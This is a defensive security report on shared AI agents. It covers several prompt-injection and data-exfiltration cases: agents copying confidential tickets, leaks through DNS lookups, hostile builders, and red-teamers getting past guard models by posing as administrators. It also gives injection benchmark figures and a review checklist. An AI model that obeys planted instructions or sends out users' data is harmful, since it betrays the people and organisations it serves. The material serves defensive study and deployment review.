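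AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow told Costello the system was working "as designed". The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of agents communicating with each other, crediting Costello and AppOmni. It left the feature on by default, though Costello thinks customers should have to opt in.

ServiceNow's reply is accurate in a narrow sense. The administrator had permission to read the confidential ticket and to change the other one, so every permission check gave the correct result. But the ordinary user chose what to copy, and the customer's own rules barred that user from reading the confidential ticket. The customer would reasonably expect those rules to hold, so I would count this as a security failure even if no component malfunctioned.

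AppOmni recommends requiring approval before agents change records or send email, and splitting agents into small teams so that one that reads tickets can't call on one with wider powers. The company sells a product that monitors agents, but customers can make both changes without it.

A shared service account with narrow permissions would also have been safer here than the administrator's own account. If it could read tickets but change only their category, the sorting agent could still have done its job but couldn't have copied one ticket's text into another. End-user accounts work best when the user has modest access and the agent reads little that strangers wrote. A powerful user's account is a poor choice for an agent that reads tickets or emails anyone can send.

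End-user accounts also don't protect against a hostile builder, and may even help one, because they expose each user to whoever writes the agent's instructions. With an agent-owned account, the risk is to the account's owner, from the agent's users. In Check Point's demonstration with the shared package store, ChatGPT read the victim's email through the victim's own Gmail connection, so every permission check would have passed there too.

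### Checking who will read the answer

In the cases of the pay folder and the ServiceNow ticket, the software checked whether an account could fetch the data, but not whether the people who would read the result were entitled to it. Kolhe (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* that this gap is general. The OAuth sign-in standard suited applications that showed data to the person who had authorised the access, but an agent in a channel may fetch data for one person and show it to everyone in it.

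Kolhe supports the argument with four critical vulnerabilities from 2025, in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, but they fit it only loosely. Three sent data to an attacker's server, and the ServiceNow flaw, which is different from the one above, let an attacker impersonate a user. They are good evidence that software should check where data is going, but they don't show how often colleagues read things in a channel that they shouldn't see. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells products for managing access.

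Under the proposed remedy, the software works out who will see the answer before it fetches anything. It finds the documents that every member of the audience may read and gives the agent a token that works only for those. In the pay example, 37 of the 40 members can't open the folder, so the agent couldn't open it either, whoever asked. The model would never receive the salaries, so it couldn't reveal them.

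The same check could have stopped the ServiceNow attack if the software had treated everyone who could read the ticket the agents were about to change as an audience. The ordinary user could read that ticket but not the confidential one, so the check would have kept the agents from fetching the confidential text to copy.

Kolhe gives no test results, and the remedy has several drawbacks. One is that an agent can use fewer documents as its audience grows. Suppose each of the channel's 40 members can open 98% of the company's documents, and the gaps fall at random. Only about 45% of the documents would then be open to all 40 members (0.98⁴⁰). Real permissions overlap much more, because companies usually grant them to whole teams. But one contractor with access to almost nothing would leave the agent with almost nothing to use.

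The software would also have to match each person's Slack account to their accounts in every connected service and keep up with changes. If a search turned up 50 documents, a channel of 40 people would need 2,000 permission checks, unless the software could check whole groups at once. Kolhe says the calculation takes milliseconds but acknowledges that it gives wrong answers if the permissions it uses are out of date.

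The audience is also hard to define. Someone who joins a Slack channel next month can usually scroll back to today's answers, and a public channel is open to most of the company. A strict check would therefore have to include everyone who could join. An answer that the agent saves in the channel's shared memory could also reach people who join after the check.

Limiting BudgetBot to pages that department heads can open would make it useless, because its purpose is to give them information from pages they can't open. The finance team could instead write a page that department heads can open, and connect BudgetBot to it. This takes more work, but it ensures that someone decides what to disclose.

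Anthropic has released a partial audience check that relies on people. Claude Tag, in public beta, can use a person's own connected apps for a request they make in a channel. Anthropic says Claude first asks the requester for permission in a prompt only they can see. The requester can then review every result before Claude posts it, or only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive.

Salaries would probably trigger the automatic check, which looks for pay records. But the check doesn't test whether other people in the channel have the same access, so it could miss a restricted document on an ordinary-looking subject. Reviewing every result is safer, but the requester has to know who else is in the channel and what they may read, and the requester may stop reading carefully after many harmless results. Administrators can require this review for everyone on the Enterprise plan but not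 on the Team plan.

Most organisations can get much of the benefit without new software by giving a channel's agent a service account that can open only what every member may read. Someone has to do Kolhe's calculation by hand to set this up, and repeat it when people join the channel or when new files appear in a folder the account can open.

If the three people with access to the pay folder want an agent for it, the personnel manager can build a second one with its own service account, in a private channel for the three of them. Anyone added to that channel later could see everyone's salary through the agent, so whoever manages its membership should treat an invitation as permission to read the folder.

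## Limiting what a hostile or misled agent can send

An account with narrow permissions limits what an agent can read, but users still type and upload confidential material themselves. The remaining controls limit what the agent can do with that material. Some of these controls barely depend on the model. For example, a network block still works when someone has fooled the model, unlike an instruction to be careful, which works only if the model follows it.

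It also matters who can change a control, because a hostile builder or someone who has stolen an editor's account can switch off anything in the agent's own settings. The table starts with the controls that depend least on the model.

| Control | Hostile builder | Altered agent | Misled agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping private data, untrusted text and outbound channels apart | Helps only if private data or the way out is missing | Same, if the editor can't add it back | Stops theft if any one of the three is missing |
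| Blocking outbound traffic | Stops the channels it covers | Same | Same |
| Domain lists and app limits set by an administrator | Stop sending, unless the recipient is on the list | Same | Same |
| App limits set by the builder | No help | Help only if the editor leaves them in place | Same as an administrator's limits, for that agent |
| Approval requests | Help only if the builder leaves them on and the user notices the problem | Same, but the editor can turn them off | Help if the user notices the problem |
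| The model's resistance to prompt injection | Very little help | Very little help | Usually works |

### Keeping three abilities apart

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that answers a sales team's email has all three, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up customers' contracts and sends replies. A stranger's email could mislead it into sending out a customer's contract, but this attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

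Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input
- B: it can access private data or sensitive systems
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

Property C is broader than Willison's version, since it includes deleting a record as well as sending one. Meta also allows an agent to have all three properties if a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely.

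The sales team could fix its agent by removing any one of the three. The agent could read email only from known senders, although an attacker might have stolen a known sender's account. It could answer general questions without access to contracts. Or it could draft replies for a person to check and send. This would keep most of the agent's usefulness, but it depends on that person reading the drafts.

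The team could also split the work between two agents, one that reads strangers' emails and one that has access to the contracts. If the first agent writes a summary for the second, the summary can include an instruction planted in an email. Passing only a customer number and a request type from a fixed list leaves much less room for instructions. An attacker could still supply the wrong customer number, so ordinary software should check that it matches the sender.

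An agent can also move from one safe combination to another. Meta's example is an agent that researches something on the web, then permanently turns off its outside communication before opening internal systems. Communication has to stay off because the web pages are still in the conversation.

The rule applies to a single session, and Meta treats each new session as a fresh start. An agent with memory doesn't start fresh, because it can save a stranger's text in one session and retrieve it in the next. If an agent has ever saved memories from untrusted material, a reviewer should count its memory as untrusted input.

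More fundamentally, the rule assumes an honest builder. A GPT that accepts contracts and calls an outside server might have only properties B and C, so it passes Meta's rule. But a hostile builder can steal the contracts using only the instructions they wrote for the GPT. Users who don't trust the builder should treat those instructions as untrusted text, which means the agent always has property A. They should then either keep private data away from the agent or make sure it can't send data out. The same applies once someone has altered an agent.

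The rule also doesn't stop an agent from misleading its user. Meta acknowledges that prompt injection can still put false information in an answer. A user who is given the wrong bank account number, for example, may lose money even if no data leaves the agent.

### Blocking outbound traffic

The safest network setting blocks every outbound connection except those to the few destinations an agent needs. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes four problems that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, kept finding during six months of testing agents. One was missing outbound controls. The others were a lack of control over who could use the agent, tools that could run any code, and passwords or keys stored where the agent could read them.

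When an agent had a strict network block, the testers couldn't connect directly to the machine it ran on and had to do everything through the agent. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to get past output filters and start again whenever the agent began refusing. They still got several keys by leading agents, step by step, to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so its account doesn't show how much the block helped.

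A network block is more effective against a hostile builder than against a malicious user. A malicious user can still get data out through the chat by reading the agent's replies, as NVIDIA's testers could, while a builder normally can't see those replies because they go to the victim. The block loses much of this advantage if the agent posts its answers in a Slack channel that the builder can read.

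NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lasting keys away from agents and using short-lived ones with narrow permissions instead. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT's connected apps keep login credentials out of the model's input, so a misled model can't reveal them. But the model can still request a confidential document through the app, and the platform will use the credentials to fetch it.

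A block also has to cover every route, and its exceptions have to be chosen carefully. ChatGPT's code container leaked data through DNS lookups even though ordinary connections failed, and the attack on Claude Cowork sent files to the attacker's account at a permitted destination. NVIDIA advises enforcing the block at every network boundary the agent touches, with controls the agent can't reach. Companies that host their own agents can do this, but ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI's network and the settings OpenAI offers.

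### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's strictest setting of this kind is Lockdown Mode. OpenAI released it for Enterprise, education and healthcare plans on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it is for people at unusually high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and most users don't need it.

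OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these effects:

| Feature | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
| --- | --- |
| Web browsing | ChatGPT uses only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports, and agent mode, which carries out tasks online | Off |
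| Code written in Canvas | Users can't allow it to use the network |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them, but it can work on files the user uploads |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

Stored pages are safer because ChatGPT doesn't have to contact the live website. Even if a planted instruction puts someone's data into a web address, the site's owner doesn't receive the request. It can still affect the answer, and because memory stays on, ChatGPT might save the instruction for later.

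On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode stops connected apps from accessing outside services live and from taking write actions that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off every app, so an administrator has to decide which apps and actions remain available. If email sending stays enabled, a hostile or misled agent can still use it to send data out.

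OpenAI advises these administrators against using untrusted apps, even just to read. A read request can leak data because the app's server receives the search terms, which might contain part of the conversation. For trusted apps, OpenAI considers reading less risky than writing, and it judges the risk of a write action by who can see the result. A comment on a public web page could expose data to anyone, while an edit to a document that only three trusted colleagues can open is much safer.

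OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to counter prompt injection, but its restrictions should also limit a hostile builder, because they don't depend on who wrote the instruction. The mode may not cover every shared agent, though. OpenAI doesn't say how it treats GPT actions or workspace agents, and workspace agents run on Codex, whose network access the mode doesn't restrict. A company should test its agents or ask OpenAI before relying on Lockdown Mode to restrict them.

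Lockdown Mode is also unlikely to stop every hidden channel. ChatGPT can still analyse uploaded files in this mode, so the mode probably wouldn't have closed the DNS channel, which OpenAI finished fixing a week after Lockdown Mode launched.

Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and a hostile agent might persuade them to do so. In a managed workspace, administrators apply the mode through a role, and its restrictions hold even if a member has another role that allows more.

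### Lists of permitted domains

The workspace controls the list of permitted domains for GPT actions, so a hostile colleague can't connect a GPT to a server that isn't on the list. Someone who takes over the GPT's editor account can't change the list either.

OpenAI warns that permitting a domain also permits all its subdomains. If a company permits the domain of a web host that gives each customer a subdomain, it permits all of those customers' subdomains too. The list covers only GPTs created in the workspace. Administrators have to control third-party GPTs through a separate setting, which can limit members to approved ones.

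After 11 December, this list will matter only to workspaces that can keep custom GPTs. ChatGPT's apps have similar lists, but leaving one empty can have the opposite effect, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

| List | What happens if it is empty |
| --- | --- |
| Domains that GPT actions may contact | GPTs made in the workspace can't use actions |
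| Email domains whose accounts members may connect to an app ("Manage domains") | Members can connect accounts from any domain |
| Shared Google drives that ChatGPT may open | ChatGPT can't open any shared drive |
| Microsoft Teams groups that ChatGPT may or may not open | These lists impose no restriction |

An administrator who clears the "Manage domains" list, expecting it to work like the list for GPT actions, would therefore allow every account instead of none.

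"Manage domains" is still useful against a hostile builder, who might connect a personal Google Drive account to an agent and have the agent save users' files there. Google Drive may be an approved service, but the builder can't connect a personal account if the list contains only the company's own email domain. The list doesn't control whom a properly connected account can write to, so an agent using the company's Gmail could still email an outsider.

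### Limits on what an app may be asked to do

Controlling whom the agent can email requires restricting the request itself. Before an email goes out, software can check the fields that the model filled in, such as the recipient, and reject any recipient outside the company, however convincing the planted instruction was.

OpenAI offers two versions of this check for workspace agents. Builders can add Connector Action Constraints to their own agent, while administrators can set parameter constraints for the whole workspace. The builder's version protects an honest builder's agent from misleading text, but a hostile builder won't add it, and an editor who alters the agent may be able to remove it. The administrator's version works in all three cases.

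A limit on who an agent can email has to fit the likely attacker. Restricting it to company addresses doesn't stop a hostile colleague, who can have the agent write to their own address. A payroll agent might need a list of two or three permitted recipients rather than a whole domain.

Builders describe the restriction in ordinary language, and a model turns it into a rule for them to review. The software enforces the rule exactly as written, so a small mistake matters. OpenAI's whitepaper describes an administrator's rule that lets a GitHub app fetch items only from repositories whose names begin with "openai/". Without the slash, the rule would also accept repositories from an account called "openai-fans". A reviewer should test each rule with a request it should reject.

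These constraints limit what the agent can request, but OpenAI warns that they don't filter what the app returns. A builder could stop the agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a search for "budget" could still return a confidential email. To keep certain material out of the results, a company has to limit what the account or app can open.

Administrators of Enterprise workspaces can do some of this in ChatGPT. For example, they can block whole shared drives in Google Drive, but not single folders or files, and they can exclude Outlook emails that carry certain sensitivity labels. OpenAI recommends testing one permitted item and one restricted item after each change. It would be sensible to run that test through the shared agent as well as in an ordinary chat.

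Apps can also gain new abilities after a company has approved them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a connection that can only read today may be able to write after an update. Where ChatGPT offers the setting, administrators can keep all new actions off until someone reviews them, or automatically allow only new read actions.

### Approval requests

An approval request puts the decision in front of a person. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, it appears as a card describing the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow the action once or, in some cases, allow future actions too. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels:

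- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before reading from the app or changing anything.
- Allow read actions: it reads freely but asks before making a change.
- Allow low-risk actions: it approves these automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused.
- Allow all actions: it can carry out supported actions without asking.

ChatGPT's standard selectors for a whole account or workspace don't offer the last option, though it may be available for an individual app. With the low-risk option, the decision depends partly on how risky OpenAI's systems rate an action.

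Workspace agents have their own approval settings, which the builder controls. By default, an agent asks for approval before every write action, but the builder can choose which write actions need approval or, where the app allows it, select "Never ask". Someone who has chosen "Always ask" for their own ChatGPT therefore can't assume that a colleague's agent will ask too.

Builders of workspace agents can turn off confirmation for external write actions, according to OpenAI's help page, although OpenAI's June whitepaper says that ChatGPT requires it. They may have a legitimate reason, such as running an agent overnight when nobody is available to approve its actions. An administrator who wants to be sure that an agent can't send email should disable the sending action rather than rely on the builder's approval setting.

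OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends that requests show reviewers the proposed effect, the resource involved and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A user is more likely to notice a problem when the request reads "Send the salary file to this outside address" than when it reads "Use Gmail".

Even when the request is clear, as the same guide points out, approving each outgoing message doesn't undo an earlier read of sensitive records, and the data may still leave through another permitted route.

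People may also approve requests out of habit. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way an otherwise sound design can fail. OpenAI had the same concern when it rejected a strict list of trusted websites, which would have produced too many warnings. Antebi and colleagues expected most users of their malicious GPT to approve its request without reading it.

These informed opinions don't measure how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them, but the concern is reasonable. Someone who approves five harmless emails a week will approve about 250 in a year, and a malicious request may look much like the others. A builder can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask only about actions that could do real damage, and by setting fixed limits on the rest. For example, an agent could add entries to the user's own calendar without asking but need approval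 to invite someone from outside the company.

### The model's own resistance

The last control is the model's ability to recognise and ignore planted instructions. Builders often try to strengthen it by adding warnings to the agent's embedded instructions or having a second model check what the agent does. NVIDIA's testers routinely got past both, sometimes just by saying they were administrators or were debugging the agent. Second models also tended to approve common programming commands, such as installing a package, which can run an attacker's code.

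OpenAI's enterprise guide calls instructions alone a weak defence and says a checking model should never be the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically. Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

Recent models do much better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark it developed with the security firm Gray Swan and British and American government AI institutes. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and operating a computer through its screen. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored close to the maximum. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in a separate browser test with 129 scenarios.

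OpenAI updated its prompt-injection test results for the GPT-5.6 models on 3 August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives separate figures for direct attacks, which are typed into the chat, and for instructions hidden in material that an agent processes. Another OpenAI model, GPT-Red, wrote the direct attacks.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
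| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hidden instructions, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hidden instructions, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks in chat | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden instructions, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Hidden instructions, average | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Hidden instructions, average | 2.94% |

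The table shows that hidden instructions were far more successful against Sol than direct attacks were, and they are the bigger worry for an agent that reads email or shared files. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol. The table doesn't show that Claude is safer than GPT-5.6, because the companies used different tests.

A model's score for resisting attacks can also depend heavily on how people use it. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The security company NeuralTrust points to a smaller gap in OpenAI's June results. Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against attacks through connectors but 0.910 against attacks through function calls, which let a model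 use a developer's own tools. A good score on standard apps may therefore not apply to tools a company has built itself.

### One planted text, 150 conversations

Even a very low failure rate can matter when many people use the same agent. In the earlier example, a planted knowledge file reached 150 conversations a week. If the model resists the planted text 99% of the time, and each conversation is independent, the chance that it resists all 150 times is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. The attack therefore has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in a given week, and would succeed 1.5 times a week on average.

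| Chance of success in each conversation | Chance of at least one success in 150 |
| --- | --- |
| 3.77%, Sol's average for hidden instructions | 99.7% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 0.2%, Opus 5's rate for one attempt | 26% |

To bring the weekly chance below 1%, the model would have to fail less than about once in 15,000 conversations.

The conversations probably aren't independent, because they all contain the same text and use the same model. A text that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the chance of at least one success is lower than it would be if the conversations were independent. Earlier tests with repeated attempts show this pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. With 100 attempts, at least one succeeded 63% of the time, compared with about 99% if the attempts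 had been independent.

The same pattern makes a successful text more damaging. Suppose 98% of planted texts never work on a particular model and the other 2% work half the time, for an average success rate of 1%. A randomly chosen text then has a 2% chance of working at least once in 150 conversations, compared with 78% if every text worked 1% of the time. But a text that does work will affect about 75 of those conversations.

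The true chance can also be higher than 78%. An attacker who can edit a shared document might notice that the text isn't working and rewrite it, making later conversations riskier. The risk may also vary with what users ask. If three of the 150 conversations each have a 50% chance of a successful attack and the others have none, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success is about 88%.

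An attacker with access to the same model can also test texts in advance and plant only one that works. In the example with a 98% failure rate, that would make success almost certain and affect about 75 conversations a week. If an administrator had limited the agent's email to company addresses, the agent still couldn't email the data from any of those conversations to an outsider.

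## Reviewing an agent before it is shared or installed

Limits on what an agent can send work best when they fit its job, so someone has to find out what the agent does before colleagues start using it. An organisation should do the same before it installs an agent that somebody else built. The review has seven steps:

1. Identify the builder. Find out who owns the agent, who else can edit it and what it is for. Microsoft advises asking the owner to justify any broad sharing, public access, outside communication or elevated permissions.
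2. Read the instructions and files, including any skills and scripts. Ask for an explanation of every line that has the agent collect something, send something or keep something from the user.
3. List the connections and accounts. For each connection, write down which server receives data, which fields or permissions it requests, and whose account the agent uses.
4. Test the agent with marked dummy data, such as an invented customer whose name appears nowhere else.
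5. Decide who may use the agent, and check that everyone in that group may see whatever the agent can open for them.
6. Name an owner who will answer questions, make changes and retire the agent when nobody needs it.
7. Write down which changes will trigger a new review, and set a date for one even if nothing changes.

Random chats are a poor test because a hostile builder can make a hidden instruction apply only in certain cases. If an agent misbehaves in one conversation out of 150, a tester who runs 20 random chats has only about a 13% chance of catching it (1 − (149/150)²⁰). The tester will learn more by uploading an invented contract, payslip and medical letter, since a data thief would want documents like these. If each document contains a different marker, the tester can tell which one the agent leaked.

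The test is worth doing even if the agent lists no connections. The Thief, the GPT that offered to play tic-tac-toe, sent out passwords without using an action.

### Checking the builder

The GPT Store shows a builder's name and sometimes a website or social media accounts. Builders must prove they control the sites and accounts they link, but a verified link is weak evidence that a builder is honest. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.8% of people who built rule-breaking GPTs had linked a LinkedIn account, compared with 5.5% of other builders.

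The researchers also checked the websites with VirusTotal, a service that combines results from dozens of security companies. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four of those companies flagged it, and found 50 such domains displayed on 446 GPTs. One builder linked 80 GPTs, including a logo designer and a news assistant, to a suspected malware site. Users had interacted with those GPTs 139,435 times, though this doesn't show how many clicked the link. Three builders linked to a clean domain that forwarded visitors to a malicious one.

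A reviewer should therefore look for evidence outside the store, for instance by contacting the company through a known address and asking whether it published the agent. Checking the builder's other work can also help, because one account may publish many malicious items. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts on ClawHub, a public registry of skills, or about 14 each. But a clean record is only weak evidence of safety, because *Technical Report* (2026) found that attackers republish the same skill under new authors' names.

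### Instructions that outsiders can't read

An outside user can't complete several of the seven steps. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) points out that the store hides a custom GPT's instructions and files, so outsiders have to judge it by its answers.

| Step | A colleague who can view the settings | An outside user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the builder | Can ask the owner and editors directly | Sees the name and links the builder chose to show |
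| Read the instructions and files | Can read them | Can't read a GPT's, but can read what is in a plugin's ZIP file |
| List connections and accounts | Can check the agent's settings | Can find the domains that a GPT's actions contact, but not where the data goes next |
| Test with dummy data | Can compare the results with the instructions | Can judge only by what the agent does |
| Decide the audience and name an owner | Can agree both with the builder | Can decide only whether to use the agent |
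| Set triggers for a new review | Can ask editors to announce changes | May never learn of a change |

Builders have a legitimate reason to keep instructions secret, because a competitor who gets the text can copy the agent. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly 90% of the instructions for popular GPTs were easy to obtain, and that plagiarism was considerable. Current models may guard their instructions better, but in 2024 secrecy did little to prevent copying and still kept ordinary users from checking a GPT.

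When an agent will handle confidential material, the user's interest in inspecting it should usually outweigh the builder's interest in keeping its instructions private, because a user can't undo a leak, while a contract can protect the builder's text. Much of the inspection doesn't require the exact wording, so a builder could publish a list of the agent's recipients, data fields and accounts without publishing the instructions. That list wouldn't reveal an instruction to give bad advice, so the builder could also let a customer's reviewer read the full text under a confidentiality agreement. If the builder refuses both, the customer should give the agent only material that it would be willing to make public.

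Plugins are easier to inspect in this respect. OpenAI tells users to look at a plugin's description, skills, apps and setup requirements before installing it. But if the plugin uses an outside server, users still can't see what that server does with the data.

### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI polices the GPT Store with automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. Its public plugin directory has a more detailed process, described in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. Developers must verify their identity as an individual or a business. Automated checks then examine the plugin's description, its skills and the tools on its MCP server. The skill scans must finish successfully before the developer can submit the plugin, but the developer can leave some other findings for the human reviewers.

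For a plugin with an MCP server, the developer also supplies a video and eight test cases, five with tasks that the plugin should complete and three with tasks that it should not. If users have to sign in, reviewers get a test account. Plugins that contain only skills don't need the test cases. Because the developer writes the test cases, passing them is better evidence that the plugin works as advertised than that it does nothing else.

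The directory's rules cover many of the problems that researchers found in GPT actions. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit collecting passwords, requesting the full conversation or adding fields "just in case". They also prohibit instructions that conceal what a plugin does, including encoded ones. A reviewer can use these rules as a checklist for private plugins, which don't need the directory's review.

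Some plugins also have an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which is separate from the identity check. OpenAI reviews these plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness. These criteria don't include security, and OpenAI warns that the badge "does not replace your organization's privacy, security, or vendor review." The lack of a badge isn't a bad sign, because OpenAI works only with selected developers in this programme.

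Where a workspace allows only approved third-party GPTs, OpenAI leaves the approval to a workspace owner, who normally can't read an outside builder's instructions. OpenAI does not verify custom apps, which organisations add themselves, and advises adding only those whose underlying application the organisation knows and trusts.

### How well store and registry review has worked

Early automated checks on GPT publishing were weak. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several prohibited romantic chatbots just by searching the store for "girlfriend".

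Rodriguez and colleagues later tested 782 GPTs found with keywords such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for each GPT, based on its title and description, then judged whether the answers broke OpenAI's rules. At least one answer broke the rules in 58.7% of the GPTs. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs. The researchers chose areas where they expected violations, so 58.7% is not an estimate for the whole store.

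GPT-4o's judgement differed from a human's on about one of 40 sample answers. If it wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers and its errors were independent, about 12% of fully compliant GPTs would fail at least one of the five requests (1 − 0.975⁵). Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity GPTs failed, so the false alarm rate was probably below 2.5%, at least in this group.

Most of the violations came from the underlying model rather than from the builders' changes. When Rodriguez and colleagues repeated 688 of the tests on ordinary GPT-4, it also broke a rule in 348 of the 382 cases (91%) where the custom GPT had done so. Reading the builder's instructions would therefore not have revealed most of these problems.

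Shen and colleagues covered far more of the store, collecting 755,297 GPTs between March and October 2024. A small OpenAI model scored their names, descriptions and example prompts, and two people checked the 3,166 it flagged. Both agreed that 2,051 broke the rules, or 0.27% of the total. In a hand-labelled sample of GPTs with medium or high scores, the model flagged 83% of the rule-breaking ones, and 74% of all the GPTs it flagged broke the rules. The method could find only GPTs that advertised a prohibited purpose, so the true number was probably higher.

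The two teams got different results when they reported their findings to OpenAI. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs, and 1,316 of them were gone two weeks later. OpenAI asked Rodriguez and colleagues to fill in a public form for each GPT, which the team considered unworkable. Only seven of its reported GPTs disappeared during the two weeks it monitored them. Shen's team had people check every GPT and reported ones that openly advertised their purpose, which may have made OpenAI's decisions easier. Five builders in Shen's data made new rule-breaking GPTs after losing earlier ones.

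These studies mostly measured things like cheating, gambling and romantic role play. Research on public skill registries is more relevant to data theft, because the researchers looked for skills that attack the people who install them.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes one search for malicious skills, in which researchers screened skills automatically, ran the suspicious ones in an isolated environment and then had people label the skills' behavior. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16%, were confirmed as malicious. In one registry, screening flagged 814 of 25,187 skills, but the researchers confirmed only 21 as malicious. Rejecting every flagged skill there would have excluded about 38 unconfirmed skills for each confirmed malicious one.

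*MalSkills* (2026) searched about 150,000 skills with a different detector. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, so 35% of the alarms were false. Of the confirmed skills, 262 came from three registries that already had security checks. Data theft was the most common behaviour, found in 89.8% of the malicious skills.

If 0.16–0.27% of skills are malicious, a team that installs 50 at random has an 8–13% chance of getting at least one. The true share could be higher because both studies counted only confirmed attacks. A team that chooses well-known skills may face a lower risk. None of these studies tested OpenAI's plugin directory, so they don't show how much its review catches.

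In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills hid the attack behind a harmless purpose. One was described as a tool for analysing shares but sent every request through a server the attacker controlled. The server's address was in the skill's text, so a reviewer could have found it by listing everywhere the skill sends requests.

Reading a skill's main text can miss attacks that exist only in the accompanying code. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that reads the main text and sends suspicious cases to a person, but code-only attacks need a separate analysis. A reviewer who can't read code should ask someone who can, or choose a skill without scripts.

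### Ten common mistakes in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio runs a security scan before a builder publishes an agent. According to Microsoft, the scan warns about three changes to the default settings: letting people use the agent without signing in, running connections on the builder's credentials, and sharing the agent with the whole organisation. These warnings help builders who don't know the risks, but a malicious builder can ignore them.

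All three are among the ten common misconfigurations that Microsoft's security researchers described in February 2026. The researchers traced them to four causes: too much exposure, weak authentication, unsafe orchestration (how the agent chooses and carries out its steps) and poor upkeep. Some have more than one cause.

| Cause | What to look for | What to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too much exposure | The whole organisation or a very large group can use the agent | A smaller group that matches the job |
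| Weak authentication | People can use the agent without signing in | Sign-in, unless the organisation has approved public use |
| Weak authentication | The agent runs on its builder's credentials | Users' own accounts, or one made for the agent |
| Weak authentication | The agent's settings contain passwords or keys | A secure store, such as Azure Key Vault |
| Unsafe orchestration | The agent makes direct web requests that bypass Microsoft's connectors, lack encryption or use unusual ports | An official connector where one exists, and encryption |
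| Unsafe orchestration | The model chooses who receives an email, or the agent emails outsiders | Fixed recipients or approved domains |
| Unsafe orchestration | The agent has MCP tools that nobody reviews | Removal of any it no longer needs |
| Unsafe orchestration | The model chooses its own steps but has no instructions | A clear purpose and limits |
| Poor upkeep | Nobody uses the agent, or one of its connections or actions | Removal |
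| Poor upkeep | The agent's owner has left | A new owner or retirement |

Microsoft illustrates the list with a help desk agent that has only simple instructions. Its builder, a member of the support team, connects it to a company database through an MCP tool, then turns off sign-in because the agent is "only" for colleagues. Anyone with the link can now use an agent that has access to internal data. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten problems, and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates an agent like it.

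Microsoft says it repeatedly sees these mistakes in real organisations, but it gives no figures for how common they are. It is also inconsistent about default credentials. It says that Copilot Studio's tools use end users' credentials by default, but also that certain tools default to the builder's. A reviewer should therefore check whose credentials each tool uses.

The ten checks on the list mainly catch careless mistakes. An agent could pass all of them and still have instructions to draw private information out of its users, so someone also has to read the instructions.

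### Why one approval isn't enough

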